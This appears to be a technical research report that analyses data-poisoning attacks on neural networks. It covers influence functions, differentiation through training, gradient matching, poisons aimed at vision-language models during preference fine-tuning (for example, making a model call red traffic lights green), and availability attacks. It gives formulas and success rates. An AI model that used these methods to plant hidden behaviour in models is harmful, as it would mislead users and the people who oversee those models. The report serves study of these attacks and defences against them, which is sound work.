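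Two factors in the formula help explain why such small changes to the images had such a large effect. The first is J, which contains the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels. The frozen network magnifies small differences, so the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by roughly the whole of that distance in feature space. A defender who inspects features might therefore notice them. The second factor is H⁻¹, which has large eigenvalues where H has small ones. This is the case in directions along which the training data vary little, and the attack pushed examples in those directions. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

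They also found that ambiguous images made the best poisons, as the factor r implies. The image in the dog trial showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77%, compared with 90% for the next least certain training image.

The 2017 experiment involved a convex problem with a small training set. The layers that turn pixels into features stayed fixed, so the experiment is weak evidence about a network trained from scratch.

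### Where the estimate breaks down

Even for the one-parameter model, the estimate is accurate only for small changes. The table compares it with exact retraining, again for the test point (1, 0.5).

| New value of x | θ after retraining | Estimated rise in test loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.041 | 0.020 | 0.0215 |
| 1.5 | 1.231 | 0.10 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

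At x = 1, the estimate is about half the true value. At x = 0, the actual effect disappears because the model predicts 0 there for every θ, so the example no longer affects the fit.

Kinks in the loss cause a different error. The support vector machine's loss is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, and its second derivative is the same however near the kink an example lies. Koh and Liang considerably overestimated influence when they computed it for this loss. After they rounded off the kink, their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

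Deep networks are harder to handle because their training loss is not convex. H can have negative eigenvalues, and many others are so close to zero that inverting H magnifies small errors. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used it on a convolutional network for handwritten digits that had not finished training after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual effects of removal had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual effects by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

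In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why the formula's predictions had matched retraining poorly in later experiments on deep networks. In their ResNet, a common type of image network, the most negative eigenvalue of H was about −5, and the regularisation, on the order of 0.0001, was too small to offset it. They also proved that the formula does not require convexity. If H is invertible, the altered training loss has a stationary point close to the old one, and the formula gives its position to first order, though a new training run may end somewhere else.

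To see how two runs separate, let Dₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the changed example. Gradient descent with step size η gives

Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Dₜ − (η/N) Jₜ, starting from D₀ = 0,

where Hₜ and Jₜ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at step t. The last term is the fresh effect of the changed example. The factor I − ηHₜ acts on the effects of all earlier steps. Where the curvature is positive, it shrinks them, and in a long run that settles at a minimum D approaches −(1/N)H⁻¹J. Where the curvature is negative, it makes them grow. With an eigenvalue of −5 and a step size of 0.001, the factor is 1.005, which would compound to about 147 over 1,000 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

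Schioppa and colleagues measured this divergence in ResNet and the language model BERT. It grew faster than linearly, and influence estimates became less accurate as training continued, even when both runs used the same batches and random choices. They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general.

The best direction for the perturbation can reverse if training stops before it converges. As an example, we train the one-parameter model from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and differentiate with respect to x at x = 2.

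| Training steps | θ | Derivative of θ with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | +0.125 |
| 5 | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| 20 | 0.997 | −0.38 |
| Until convergence | 1 | −0.40 |

Early in training, θ is too small, and a larger x pushes it up more. Later, the model already fits the point, and a larger x makes it overshoot. An attacker can therefore raise the model's prediction by increasing x if the victim stops training after five steps, or by decreasing x if the victim stops after ten.

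The estimate's weakness also affects defenders trying to trace a poisoned model's behaviour back to its training data. *Delta-Influence* reports that leading estimators, including EK-FAC, often fail to identify the responsible examples. EK-FAC replaces H with a structured approximation that takes little computation to invert.

### Differentiating through the training steps

The recursion for D remains correct when the loss is not convex or the victim stops early, as long as each step is differentiable, so an attacker could use it in place of the influence formula. But D is a p × d matrix, which for a million parameters and one CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) has about three billion entries. Practical methods therefore run the calculation backwards. They start with a total of zero and the vector a = g at the final parameters. For each step, from last to first, they add −(η/N)Jₜᵀa to the total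 and then multiply a by I − ηHₜ. The final total is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the training example. This calculation uses only vectors, but it needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order.

Back-gradient optimisation, the 2017 method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, recovers the earlier parameters by running the training steps in reverse, but it loses precision. When a training step brings nearby parameters closer together, reversing it moves them apart and magnifies any rounding error. In the one-parameter example, each training step multiplies the difference between two parameter values by 0.75, so reversing twenty steps magnifies an error about 315 times. Engstrom and colleagues add that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible in general.

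Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, report that the 2017 attack compromised simple models but failed on deep networks, even though it traced their training through 60 to 200 steps. They differentiated through only two steps, arguing that the first few supply most of the gradient and that numerical errors accumulate with each further step. They also noted that an exact gradient can be the wrong goal, because the attacker does not know the victim's random starting parameters or batch order, and poisons tuned to one training run failed in others. They therefore averaged the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each network from new random parameters once it had finished training.

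Looking only two steps ahead can give a derivative with the wrong size or sign. For the one-parameter model, starting from the finished fit gives −0.175, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. Starting from θ = 0 gives +0.125, which has the wrong sign. Networks at different stages can therefore give different directions, and their average is a compromise that is not guaranteed to be the best change for the finished model.

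The procedure took a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, or about six hours on one graphics processor for 500 poisons. Geiping and colleagues give a higher figure of roughly 8,900, which also includes the ordinary updates between poisoning steps and the networks' initial training.

When an attacker altered 1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks trained from scratch on the dataset gave the chosen test image the attacker's label in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 and slightly remap the colours. An older heuristic, which makes a poison's features resemble those of the target image, never succeeded in the same setting. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the newer attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time against models trained by Google's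 Cloud AutoML service, which the researchers could not inspect.

Poisons made on one network may not work as well on another. Those made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on VGG13, an older design, but those made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20.

All of these were targeted attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, described practical availability attacks on deep networks as an open problem because existing ones altered a large share of the training set. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues used their exact gradients, which they call metagradients, to build a practical availability attack on CIFAR-10. It lowered the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, whereas the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one under the same rules. They altered the first 1,000 images rather than selecting which ones to alter.

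Each update followed the sign of the gradient, as in the ℓ∞ rule above. To find the smoother training routine that the method needs, Engstrom and colleagues shifted the training images slightly in a random direction, shifted them again by the same amount, and retrained each time to check whether the parameters moved in the same direction both times. With standard routines they often did not, and a gradient computed at one point is then useless a short distance away. Several modifications, including averaging neighbouring values in the network instead of taking their maximum, improved the agreement but slightly reduced accuracy.

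The method can handle models with up to two billion parameters, but the researchers tested poisoning only on CIFAR-10. Two of them also developed MAGIC, which, according to *Small edits, large models* (2026), differentiates through all of training to estimate the effect of removing a document.

### Small edits at larger scale

Exact differentiation still takes as much compute as several training runs for every gradient. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) returned to the influence formula, which takes less compute, and tested whether an approximate version could guide an attack on whole networks. They approximated H⁻¹ with EK-FAC, chose the 100 training examples with the strongest influence on the target, and perturbed them according to JᵀH⁻¹g.

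On CIFAR-10, the 100 altered images made up 0.2% of the 45,000 training images, and the researchers describe the changes as imperceptible. They attacked each of 200 test images ten times, once with each class as the target. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model chose that class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because the model picks exactly one of the ten classes for each image. If the model still chose the target class in the 200 trials where it had done so before the attack, the attack changed its prediction to the target in about 30% of the other 1,800.

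Random noise of the same size had much less effect, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. In some trials the attack had nearly as much effect as replacing all 100 images with copies of the test image under the wrong label, though on the whole replacement had the larger effect. The attack transferred only weakly between two types of network, and it transferred better from a simple convolutional network to a ResNet than in the other direction. The published comparison shows the best result for each pair of classes, which makes transfer look more dependable than it is.

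The victim in these experiments trained on clean data for nine passes and on the altered images only in the tenth and last pass. Schioppa and colleagues found influence estimates reliable for this kind of short continuation. Rosser and colleagues report that the effects fade with longer retraining, and say there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full training.

Their results on language models were weaker still. They trained a small transformer to encrypt text by shifting letters along the alphabet, then tried to make it use the wrong shift. The attack raised the probability of the wrong answer, but the model usually still assigned a high probability to the right one. The attack also changed the numerical vectors that represent the letters, which someone who can only edit text could not do.

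A more realistic test tried to make a model favour one animal's name where another belonged. The model had eight million parameters and was trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. Because text is made of discrete units, the researchers had to convert the calculated change into word replacements, which altered about a tenth of each of 100 stories. These stories made up 0.16% of the data in the final stretch of training and about 0.005% of the whole collection. The intended animal's probability rose more than the others' did, but the model's ranking of possible words changed at only 0.1% of positions on average. Rosser and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to errors in EK-FAC and the difficulty of optimising over discrete text. The smaller poison fraction would also weaken the attack, since the predicted effect is proportional to it.

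Choosing examples by their influence is a further compromise, because standard influence measures the effect of changing an example's weight. That effect can be zero for an example worth editing, as it was for the point (2, 2). In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting examples with rewriting them in four open language models with between one and seven billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, and retrained the models.

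Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Replacing their answers but keeping the questions shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, and more strongly than making the same replacements in randomly chosen examples. This supports using the influence ranking to choose which examples to change, even though the prediction it came from was unreliable. But Luo and colleagues replaced entire answers with ones that openly demonstrated the desired behaviour, so their experiment does not show whether small, disguised edits to those examples would be enough.

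## How does gradient matching work, and when does it choose the wrong direction?

Gradient matching, the method that Geiping and colleagues used on ImageNet, does not require inverting a Hessian or differentiating through a training run. More recently, *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, used it to test defences for networks trained from scratch.

### The objective

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. Adding a copy of the photograph labelled "Labrador" to the training data would do this, because the copy would contribute g, the parameter gradient of the attacker's loss, to the training steps. The attacker instead tries to make correctly labelled Labrador photographs produce a similar gradient.

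Write S for the sum of the parameter gradients of the P poisoned examples. The attacker then minimises

B(δ) = 1 − g·S / (‖g‖₂ ‖S‖₂), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every poisoned example.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and S, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The parameters stay fixed at the values of a network trained on clean data. The calculation takes little computation because it needs only one such network and the poisoned examples. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours of GPU time, and estimate that MetaPoison would have taken over 500 days.

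Ideally, the average poison gradient would equal g in both length and direction throughout training. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because gradient lengths vary dramatically between stages of training. Lengths also differ within a single stage. A trained network usually classifies its Labrador photographs confidently, so their gradients are short, whereas g is long because the network assigns almost no probability to the otter being a Labrador. A small change to the pixel values may turn a gradient but leave it far too short.

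A drawback of the cosine is that it ignores the length of the poison gradient. A poison gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 lowers the attacker's loss about eleven times as much in one step as a gradient of length 0.01 with a cosine of 0.9. Geiping and colleagues found that on small networks, and especially thin ones, matching the squared distance between the gradients, which takes length into account, made a stronger attack.

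### One training step and the influence formula

Gradient matching is closely related to influence functions. Let G be the average parameter gradient over all N training examples, including the poisons. One step of gradient descent subtracts ηG from the parameters, so to first order it changes the attacker's loss A by −η g·G. Moving example i by δ changes G by Jδ/N, which changes A by a further

−(η/N) g·Jδ = −(η/N) (Jᵀg)·δ.

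The change with ℓ∞ norm at most ε that lowers A the most is δ = ε sign(Jᵀg), by the dual-norm result. The influence formula gave ε sign(JᵀH⁻¹g) for the same task, so the answer for one training step is the influence answer with H replaced by the identity matrix.

Strictly, this is the direction that increases the inner product g·S, and the cosine has a slightly different gradient. If c is the current cosine, its derivative with respect to the poisoned example is

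Jᵀ(g/‖g‖₂ − c S/‖S‖₂) / ‖S‖₂.

When the poison gradient is perpendicular to g, c is zero and this points along Jᵀg. As the alignment improves, the second term cancels the part of the change that would only lengthen S.

Leaving out H can reverse the answer. Take a model with two parameters and a training example with one adjustable number x, and let

g = (1, 1), J = (3, −2) and H = diag(10, 1).

Then Jᵀg = 3 − 2 = 1, so the one-step rule increases x. But JᵀH⁻¹g = 3/10 − 2 = −1.7, so increasing x raises the attacker's loss after full retraining, and the attacker should have decreased x.

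Increasing x pushes the first parameter in the attacker's favour with strength 3 and the second against the attacker with strength 2, so the first training step helps the attacker overall. However, the training loss curves ten times as sharply in the first parameter, so that parameter soon stops moving, while the second keeps moving for much longer.

The recursion from the previous section shows when the sign changes. If g, J and H stay constant, the fall in the attacker's loss after t steps, per unit increase in x and multiplied by N, is g·[I − (I − ηH)ᵗ]H⁻¹J. With a step size of 0.01, this gives:

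| Training steps | Fall in the attacker's loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.010 |
| 5 | +0.025 |
| 10 | +0.004 |
| 11 | −0.003 |
| 20 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.97 |
| Until convergence | −1.7 |

The poison therefore helps for the first ten steps and does harm from the eleventh. With a step size of 0.1, the sign would change at the second step.

Good alignment can rule out a reversal. If the poisons change the training gradient exactly in the direction of g, the attacker's loss after retraining falls, to first order, by a positive multiple of g·H⁻¹g, which is positive whenever all the eigenvalues of H are positive. Alignment can also be imperfect. Let κ be the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. H⁻¹ rotates g by an angle whose sine is at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so any change in the training gradient whose cosine with g exceeds that number lowers the attacker's loss after retraining, to first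 order. In the example, κ is 10, so the threshold is 0.82, but the actual cosine is only 0.20.

For κ = 1,000, the threshold is already 0.998. In deep networks, H has near-zero and negative eigenvalues, so no realistic alignment meets this condition. Whether gradient matching finds a useful direction for such a network must therefore be tested experimentally.

The victim's choice of optimiser can also reverse the direction. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If the first parameter's recent gradients in the example had been ten times as large as the second's, the pushes would be in the ratio 0.3 to −2. Increasing x would then raise the attacker's loss on the first step.

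### When a step lowers the attacker's loss

Even when g and G point in similar directions, a large step can overshoot. Suppose the gradient of A has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. If γ is the angle between g and G, the standard descent inequality gives

A(θ − ηG) ≤ A(θ) − η ‖g‖₂ ‖G‖₂ cos γ + ½Lη² ‖G‖₂².

The right-hand side is smaller than A(θ) when

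ηL < 2 cos γ ‖g‖₂ / ‖G‖₂.

Geiping and colleagues state a similar condition in their Proposition 1, but they invert the ratio, writing it as ‖G‖₂/‖g‖₂. The proof in their appendix uses the correct ratio but omits the ½ from the descent inequality. This gives a factor of 1 instead of 2, which only makes the condition stricter than necessary.

When the training gradient is longer than the attacker's, the inverted ratio makes the printed condition allow step sizes that are too large. For example, let A = ½θ², so that L = 1, and let θ = 1. The attacker's gradient is then 1. Suppose the training gradient is 10, so the two are perfectly aligned. The printed condition allows any step size up to almost 10, but a step size of 1 takes θ to −9 and raises A from 0.5 to 40.5. The correct limit is 0.2, which takes θ to −1 and leaves A at 0.5. When the training gradient is shorter than the attacker's, the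 printed condition is stricter than necessary.

According to the proposition, the gradient of the attacker's loss A also goes to zero if the cosine stays above some positive number from some step onwards. The victim would then unwittingly train the model to a stationary point of A. This conclusion does not follow, even with the ratio corrected. Suppose that the training loss is ½θ², the attacker's loss is ½(θ + 1)², and training starts at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1. Both gradients point the same way at every step, and the corrected condition always holds. But training converges to θ = 0, where the attacker's loss has fallen from 2 to 0.5 and its gradient is still 1.

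The proof is wrong because it assumes that every step makes as much progress as the largest permitted step would. The actual steps become much shorter as the training gradient shrinks. The printed version fails on the same example if the victim reduces the step size as θ shrinks. Alignment guarantees that the attacker's loss falls at each sufficiently small step, but training can still stop before the loss is low enough to change the label.

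### Does the alignment last?

Proposition 1 assumes that the gradients are aligned at almost every training step, which Geiping and colleagues call its strongest assumption. The attack aligns them at one fixed set of parameters, but the victim's model starts from random parameters and passes through many others during training. If perturbations could be any size, the attacker could solve this problem by using a copy of the target image with the attacker's label as the poison, since its gradient would match the target's at any parameters. With a small perturbation, the gradients aren't guaranteed to stay aligned as the parameters change.

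The assumption is also about the whole training gradient, but the objective B includes only the poisons. If the attacker poisons 1% of the data and the average clean example's gradient has an inner product of −1 with g, the average poison's gradient must have one above 99 to outweigh the clean data.

Geiping and colleagues trained two 18-layer ResNets, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. They measured the cosine between g and the gradient of each training batch, and averaged it over each pass through the data. The average was positive early in both runs. It stayed positive in the poisoned run but later became negative in the clean run, which means that clean training was then raising the attacker's loss.

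This is good evidence that the poisons work by changing the gradient's direction, and that they still do so at parameters far from the ones used to make them. It is weaker evidence for the assumption, because an average over a whole pass can be positive even if the values at many steps are not.

The condition on step size is harder to check because nobody knows L for a real network. Geiping and colleagues substitute 1 for ηL because, they argue, gradient descent converges only when ηL is below 1. But their argument applies to the curvature of the training loss, while L in the proposition measures the curvature of the attacker's loss, which may be sharper.

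### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of a target image and a class to poison, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. They counted a success only if the network gave the target the attacker's label. With 1% of the training images changed by at most 16 per pixel value, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on an 18-layer ResNet, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Two objectives that instead make the poisons' features resemble the target's succeeded less than 4% of the time. These had worked when the victim only fine-tuned an existing network, whose features hardly change.

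One public benchmark has 100 fixed cases and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 in 1% of the images. On this benchmark, poisons made on an 18-layer ResNet succeeded 45% of the time on the same design and 36% on MobileNet-V2, but only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Poisons made on a mixture of all three designs succeeded 35% of the time on VGG11. The directions from one network are therefore partly specific to its architecture.

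Ordinary data augmentation, in which the victim randomly crops and flips the training images, also hindered the attack, reducing its success rate from 100% to 32.5% in a separate test. The rate recovered to 91% when the researchers accounted for these transformations while making the poisons.

On ImageNet, changing pixel values by at most 8 in 0.1% of the images, or more than a thousand photographs, compromised a 34-layer ResNet. The 80% success rate reported earlier, for poisoning 0.05% of the images, is imprecise. The researchers trained one network per case on ImageNet and usually used ten cases, so the figure probably means eight successes out of ten, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML service, poisoning 0.1% of the images with changes of up to 32. The attacker's label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs but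 came first in only one.

These results are from 2020. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports how often gradient matching succeeded against each of 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. The attack was generally effective, but its success varied substantially from image to image, which suggests that an average over ten targets depends a good deal on which ten the researchers draw.

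### Finding the direction from two input gradients

Computing Jᵀg usually requires differentiating a gradient. *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Zheng and Li, 2021) derives nearly the same direction from two ordinary input gradients.

They start from the parameter change that the attacker wants, which is −αg for a small positive α. Gradient descent should make this change only if the poisoned training data have no higher loss at the new parameters θ − αg than at θ. Zheng and Li call this a necessary condition. Write q(θ) for the input gradient of the training loss at the poisoned examples. If θ minimises the training loss on the unmodified data, a first-order expansion in δ turns the condition into

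δ·[q(θ − αg) − q(θ)] ≤ 0.

The attacker should therefore move the examples in the direction q(θ) − q(θ − αg). The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since training may not reach the desired parameters even if the loss is lower there.

Zheng and Li then justify this direction with two propositions. First, moving the examples by a small positive multiple of Jᵀg cannot, to first order, raise the attacker's loss after one training step, because the resulting change in the loss is a negative multiple of ‖Jᵀg‖₂², or zero. Second, q(θ) − q(θ − αg) is approximately αJᵀg when α is small, because J also describes how the input gradient changes with the parameters.

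We can check the approximation on the one-parameter model from the first section, which fits the point (2, 2) exactly with θ = 1. The input gradient there is θ(2θ − 2), which is 0 at θ = 1. With g = 1 and α = 0.1, the shifted parameter is θ − αg = 0.9, where the input gradient is −0.18. The difference is 0.18, close to the exact αJᵀg of 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. Comparing input gradients at two parameter values can therefore give a useful direction even when one of the gradients is zero.

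The propositions concern a single training step and leave out H, so the reversal in the two-parameter example applies to this method too. In practice, Zheng and Li kept training several networks as they adjusted the poisons.

In reported tests on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 88 of 90 attempts when the attacker knew the victim's architecture and poisoned 1% of the training images. When the attacker had to guess the architecture, the success rate was between 75% and 88%, depending on which one the attacker used. On the larger networks, each step of making the poisons took about half as long as with MetaPoison.

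The 90 attempts are not independent, because they cover three target images for each of three architectures, with ten retrainings each, and by default the attacker always tried to get a bird classified as a dog. The poisons also contained a slight colour shift and a 10% blend of the target image, which can change a pixel value by up to about 25. The success rate is therefore not directly comparable with that of Geiping and colleagues, who kept the whole change within the stated pixel budget.

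### Poisons that survive retraining

MetaPoison accounted for the victim's unpredictable training run by averaging over many networks. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) look for poisons that still work on the network least favourable to the attack.

In principle, they would consider every model with a low loss on the poisoned training data and minimise the attacker's loss on the worst of them. That is too hard to compute, so they search only within a distance ρ of one trained network:

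minimise, over the poisons, the maximum of A(θ + v) over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ.

To first order, the worst v has length ρ and points along g. The poisons then match the gradient of A at θ + v instead of at θ. If R is the Hessian of A with respect to the parameters, the new gradient is approximately

g + ρ R g/‖g‖₂.

The extra term comes from the curvature of the attacker's loss, so an attack that works only in a narrow region of parameters scores badly. But this term does not replace H⁻¹, because it adds weight to parameters in which the attacker's loss is steeply curved, while H⁻¹ reduces the weight of those in which the training loss is steeply curved. If the two losses had the same curvature in the two-parameter example, a search distance of 0.1 would change Jᵀg from 1 to about 3, whereas full retraining gives −1.7. The approximation also does not check that the model at θ + v has a low training loss,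 so a victim's training might never produce that model.

He and colleagues nevertheless found an improvement in every setting they compared on CIFAR-10. These are the success rates on an 18-layer ResNet:

| Largest change per pixel value | Training images poisoned | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 63.4% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 1% | 35.4% | 48.4% |
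| 8 | 0.2% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

Most of these gains are modest compared with the reported standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points. The clearest is the 13-point gain when 1% of the images were changed, with a change size of 8. In the same setting on CIFAR-100, the success rate rose from 62.1% to 86.8%.

The table also suggests that success depended more on the size of the changes than on the number of poisoned images. In the first-order formula, the effect is proportional to ε times the poison fraction, so poisoning a fifth as many images should reduce it more than halving the change to each. Instead, poisoning a fifth as many images reduced the success of ordinary gradient matching from 72.9% to 63.4%, whereas halving the changes reduced it to 35.4%. A success rate does not measure the loss directly, but such a large difference is hard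 to reconcile with a linear effect. This is probably because a larger budget improves the poisons' alignment as well as strengthening their push.

Ordinary gradient matching did worse here than in its original paper. He and colleagues attribute this to training for 160 passes through the data instead of 40. The two-parameter example shows one way more training can weaken a poison, but the experiments also reduced the step size at different points, so the worse result does not show that curvature was responsible.

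He and colleagues also varied the victim's training. Gradient matching succeeded 73.1% of the time when the victim used ordinary gradient descent and 80.2% when it used Adam, so in practice Adam's rescaling did not make the direction wrong. Changing the architecture lowered success to 42.9% on VGG11 and 36.2% on a vision transformer, a newer design that already had some training on other images. The sharpness-aware version raised these to 47.6% and 41.5%, even though it searches only among networks with the attacker's architecture.

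### How much alignment is enough for many steps?

Proposition 1 assumes that alignment lasts. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) instead bound how quickly it can disappear. Their bound gives a starting alignment large enough to last for a given number of steps.

One attack poisons vision-language models, which answer questions about images, during a kind of fine-tuning called direct preference optimisation. Each training example has an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The attacker changes only the images, and the preferences remain correct. The attacker's loss A is the model's average score for the correct answer on the target images minus its average score for the attacker's answer. When A is negative, the attack has worked on average.

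Let a = g·G be the inner product between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient, and let a₀ be its value when fine-tuning begins. Suppose that G never has length greater than C, and that a changes by at most K times the distance the parameters move. In t steps the parameters move at most tηC, so the inner product is still at least a₀ − tηKC. Applying the descent inequality to each step and adding up the results gives Jian and Yang's main theorem:

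A(θₜ) ≤ A(θ₀) − ηt(a₀ − D), where D = (η/2)[KC(t − 1) + LC²].

They call D the drift penalty. The theorem guarantees that A is negative after t steps if

a₀ > A(θ₀)/(ηt) + D.

The first term on the right falls as training continues, because more steps allow more progress. The drift penalty rises, because the starting alignment becomes less informative about later steps. For small step sizes, the threshold is lowest after about (1/η)√(2A(θ₀)/(KC)) steps, when it is about √(2KC A(θ₀)).

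For example, let A(θ₀) = 2, K = C = L = 1 and η = 0.01. The threshold is lowest after 200 steps, when it is 2. It is 4.25 after 50 steps, because there has been too little training, and also after 800 steps, because the alignment may have drifted away. K depends partly on H, since H determines how the training gradient changes as the parameters move. Strong curvature therefore raises the threshold, an effect the one-step rule cannot capture.

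The theorem also gives a poison fraction, which Jian and Yang measure against the clean training set. If g has an average inner product of p̄ with the poison gradients and c̄ with the clean ones, a threshold κ requires p̄ to exceed κ and the fraction to exceed

(κ − c̄)/(p̄ − κ),

assuming that the clean data alone fall short of the threshold. With κ = 2 and c̄ = 0, poisons amounting to 2% of the clean set suffice if p̄ is above 102. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack with weaker poisons may also succeed.

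Jian and Yang compared several kinds of poison on Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. Their experiments included three tasks: making the model name one politician in photographs of another, call red cars blue, and call red traffic lights green. The poisoning changed each pixel value by at most 8, and they measured success on new, unaltered images.

| Kind of poison | Politicians (2% poison) | Cars (5% poison) | Traffic lights (2% poison) |
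|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, most useful poisons selected | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Gradient matching, poisons selected at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Random noise of the same maximum size | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Swapped preferences, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The random-noise control matters because the poisoned pairs affect the model even without a perturbation. In the car task, each pair teaches the model to prefer "blue" to "red", although only for blue cars. The control used the same kind of pairs and almost never worked, so the direction of the perturbation caused most of the effect. Gradient matching did about as well as openly swapping the preferred and rejected answers, which an inspector could notice. The poisoned models still answered correctly on 86% to 98% of ordinary test images from the classes the attacker had altered.

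The attacker in these experiments knew the exact starting parameters for fine-tuning, and the victim made only two passes through the data. This setting is much easier to attack than training from scratch, because the attacker can align the gradients at the actual starting point. The victim also used AdamW, a version of Adam, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so the success rates do not directly test the theorem's threshold. Jian and Yang leave the extension to AdamW for future work.

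## Should a poison raise or lower the loss of the example it changes?

Unlike the targeted attacks above, the best-known availability attacks make faint changes to all or most of the training images. Researchers often present these attacks as a way for people to protect their photographs from anyone who scrapes them to train a model. This report still calls the owner who alters the photographs the attacker.

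In 2021, one group changed images to raise the images' own loss, and another changed them to lower it. Both reported large drops in accuracy.

### Four objectives

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, lower the loss of every image. With cross-entropy, an example's parameter gradient shrinks towards zero along with its loss, so an image with almost no loss should leave the network almost nothing to learn. Their error-minimising noise solves

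min over θ and δ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Huang and colleagues train the model and adjust the noise to reduce the same loss. They alternate between the two steps, deliberately training the model only a little each time.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raise the loss instead. They train a network on clean data, hold its parameters fixed at θ₀, and solve

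max over δ of Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀), with the same kind of budget.

This error-maximising noise turns every training image into an adversarial example that keeps its original label. In a class-targeted version, the noise lowers the loss measured against a wrong label, which is the same for all images of a class.

A third method aligns gradients. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, take the cosine objective of gradient matching and apply it to the whole training set. The attacker's loss is now the reverse cross-entropy on the unaltered images,

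ℓ′ = −log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This loss is low when the network is wrong. The attacker wants the training gradient on the altered images to point the same way as the gradient of ℓ′, so that each training step makes the network worse on the originals. Since the ordinary loss is ℓ = −log p, differentiating both gives, for each image,

∇ℓ′ = −(p/(1 − p)) ∇ℓ.

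The target is the negative of the clean training gradient, with each image weighted by the odds the network assigns to its correct class. An image whose correct class has probability 0.99 gets a weight of 99, which offsets its small ordinary gradient. If the attacker negated the ordinary loss without this weighting, the few images with a low correct-class probability would dominate the target.

This objective sets no target for an altered image's own loss. If the one-parameter model is instead trained on the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), then θ = 1.4 and the second point's parameter gradient is 2 × (2.8 − 3) = −0.4. An attacker who wants to reverse this gradient has to increase x. The gradient reaches zero near x = 2.14 and is positive beyond that. Over the same range, the point's loss falls from 0.02 to zero, then rises, passing 0.02 again near x = 2.29. An attacker with the same aim would therefore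 lower the loss with a budget of 0.1 but raise it with a budget of 0.4.

*TensorClog* (2019), an earlier method, tries to make the training gradients vanish, which in this example means stopping at x = 2.14. Fowl and colleagues say it was mainly meant for victims who reuse a known network with frozen features. A gradient that vanishes at one set of parameters need not vanish at the random parameters where training from scratch begins, which may explain why the method did poorly in their tests.

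The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on a fully poisoned set, with each pixel value changed by at most 8. The figures come from different training routines, whose accuracy on clean data ranged from 93% to 95%.

| Noise in every training image | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% |
| Vanishing gradients (TensorClog's objective) | 84.2% |
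| Gradient alignment, victim's training routine unknown | 55.3% |
| Gradient alignment, victim's training routine known | 36.8% |
| Error-minimising | 19.9% |
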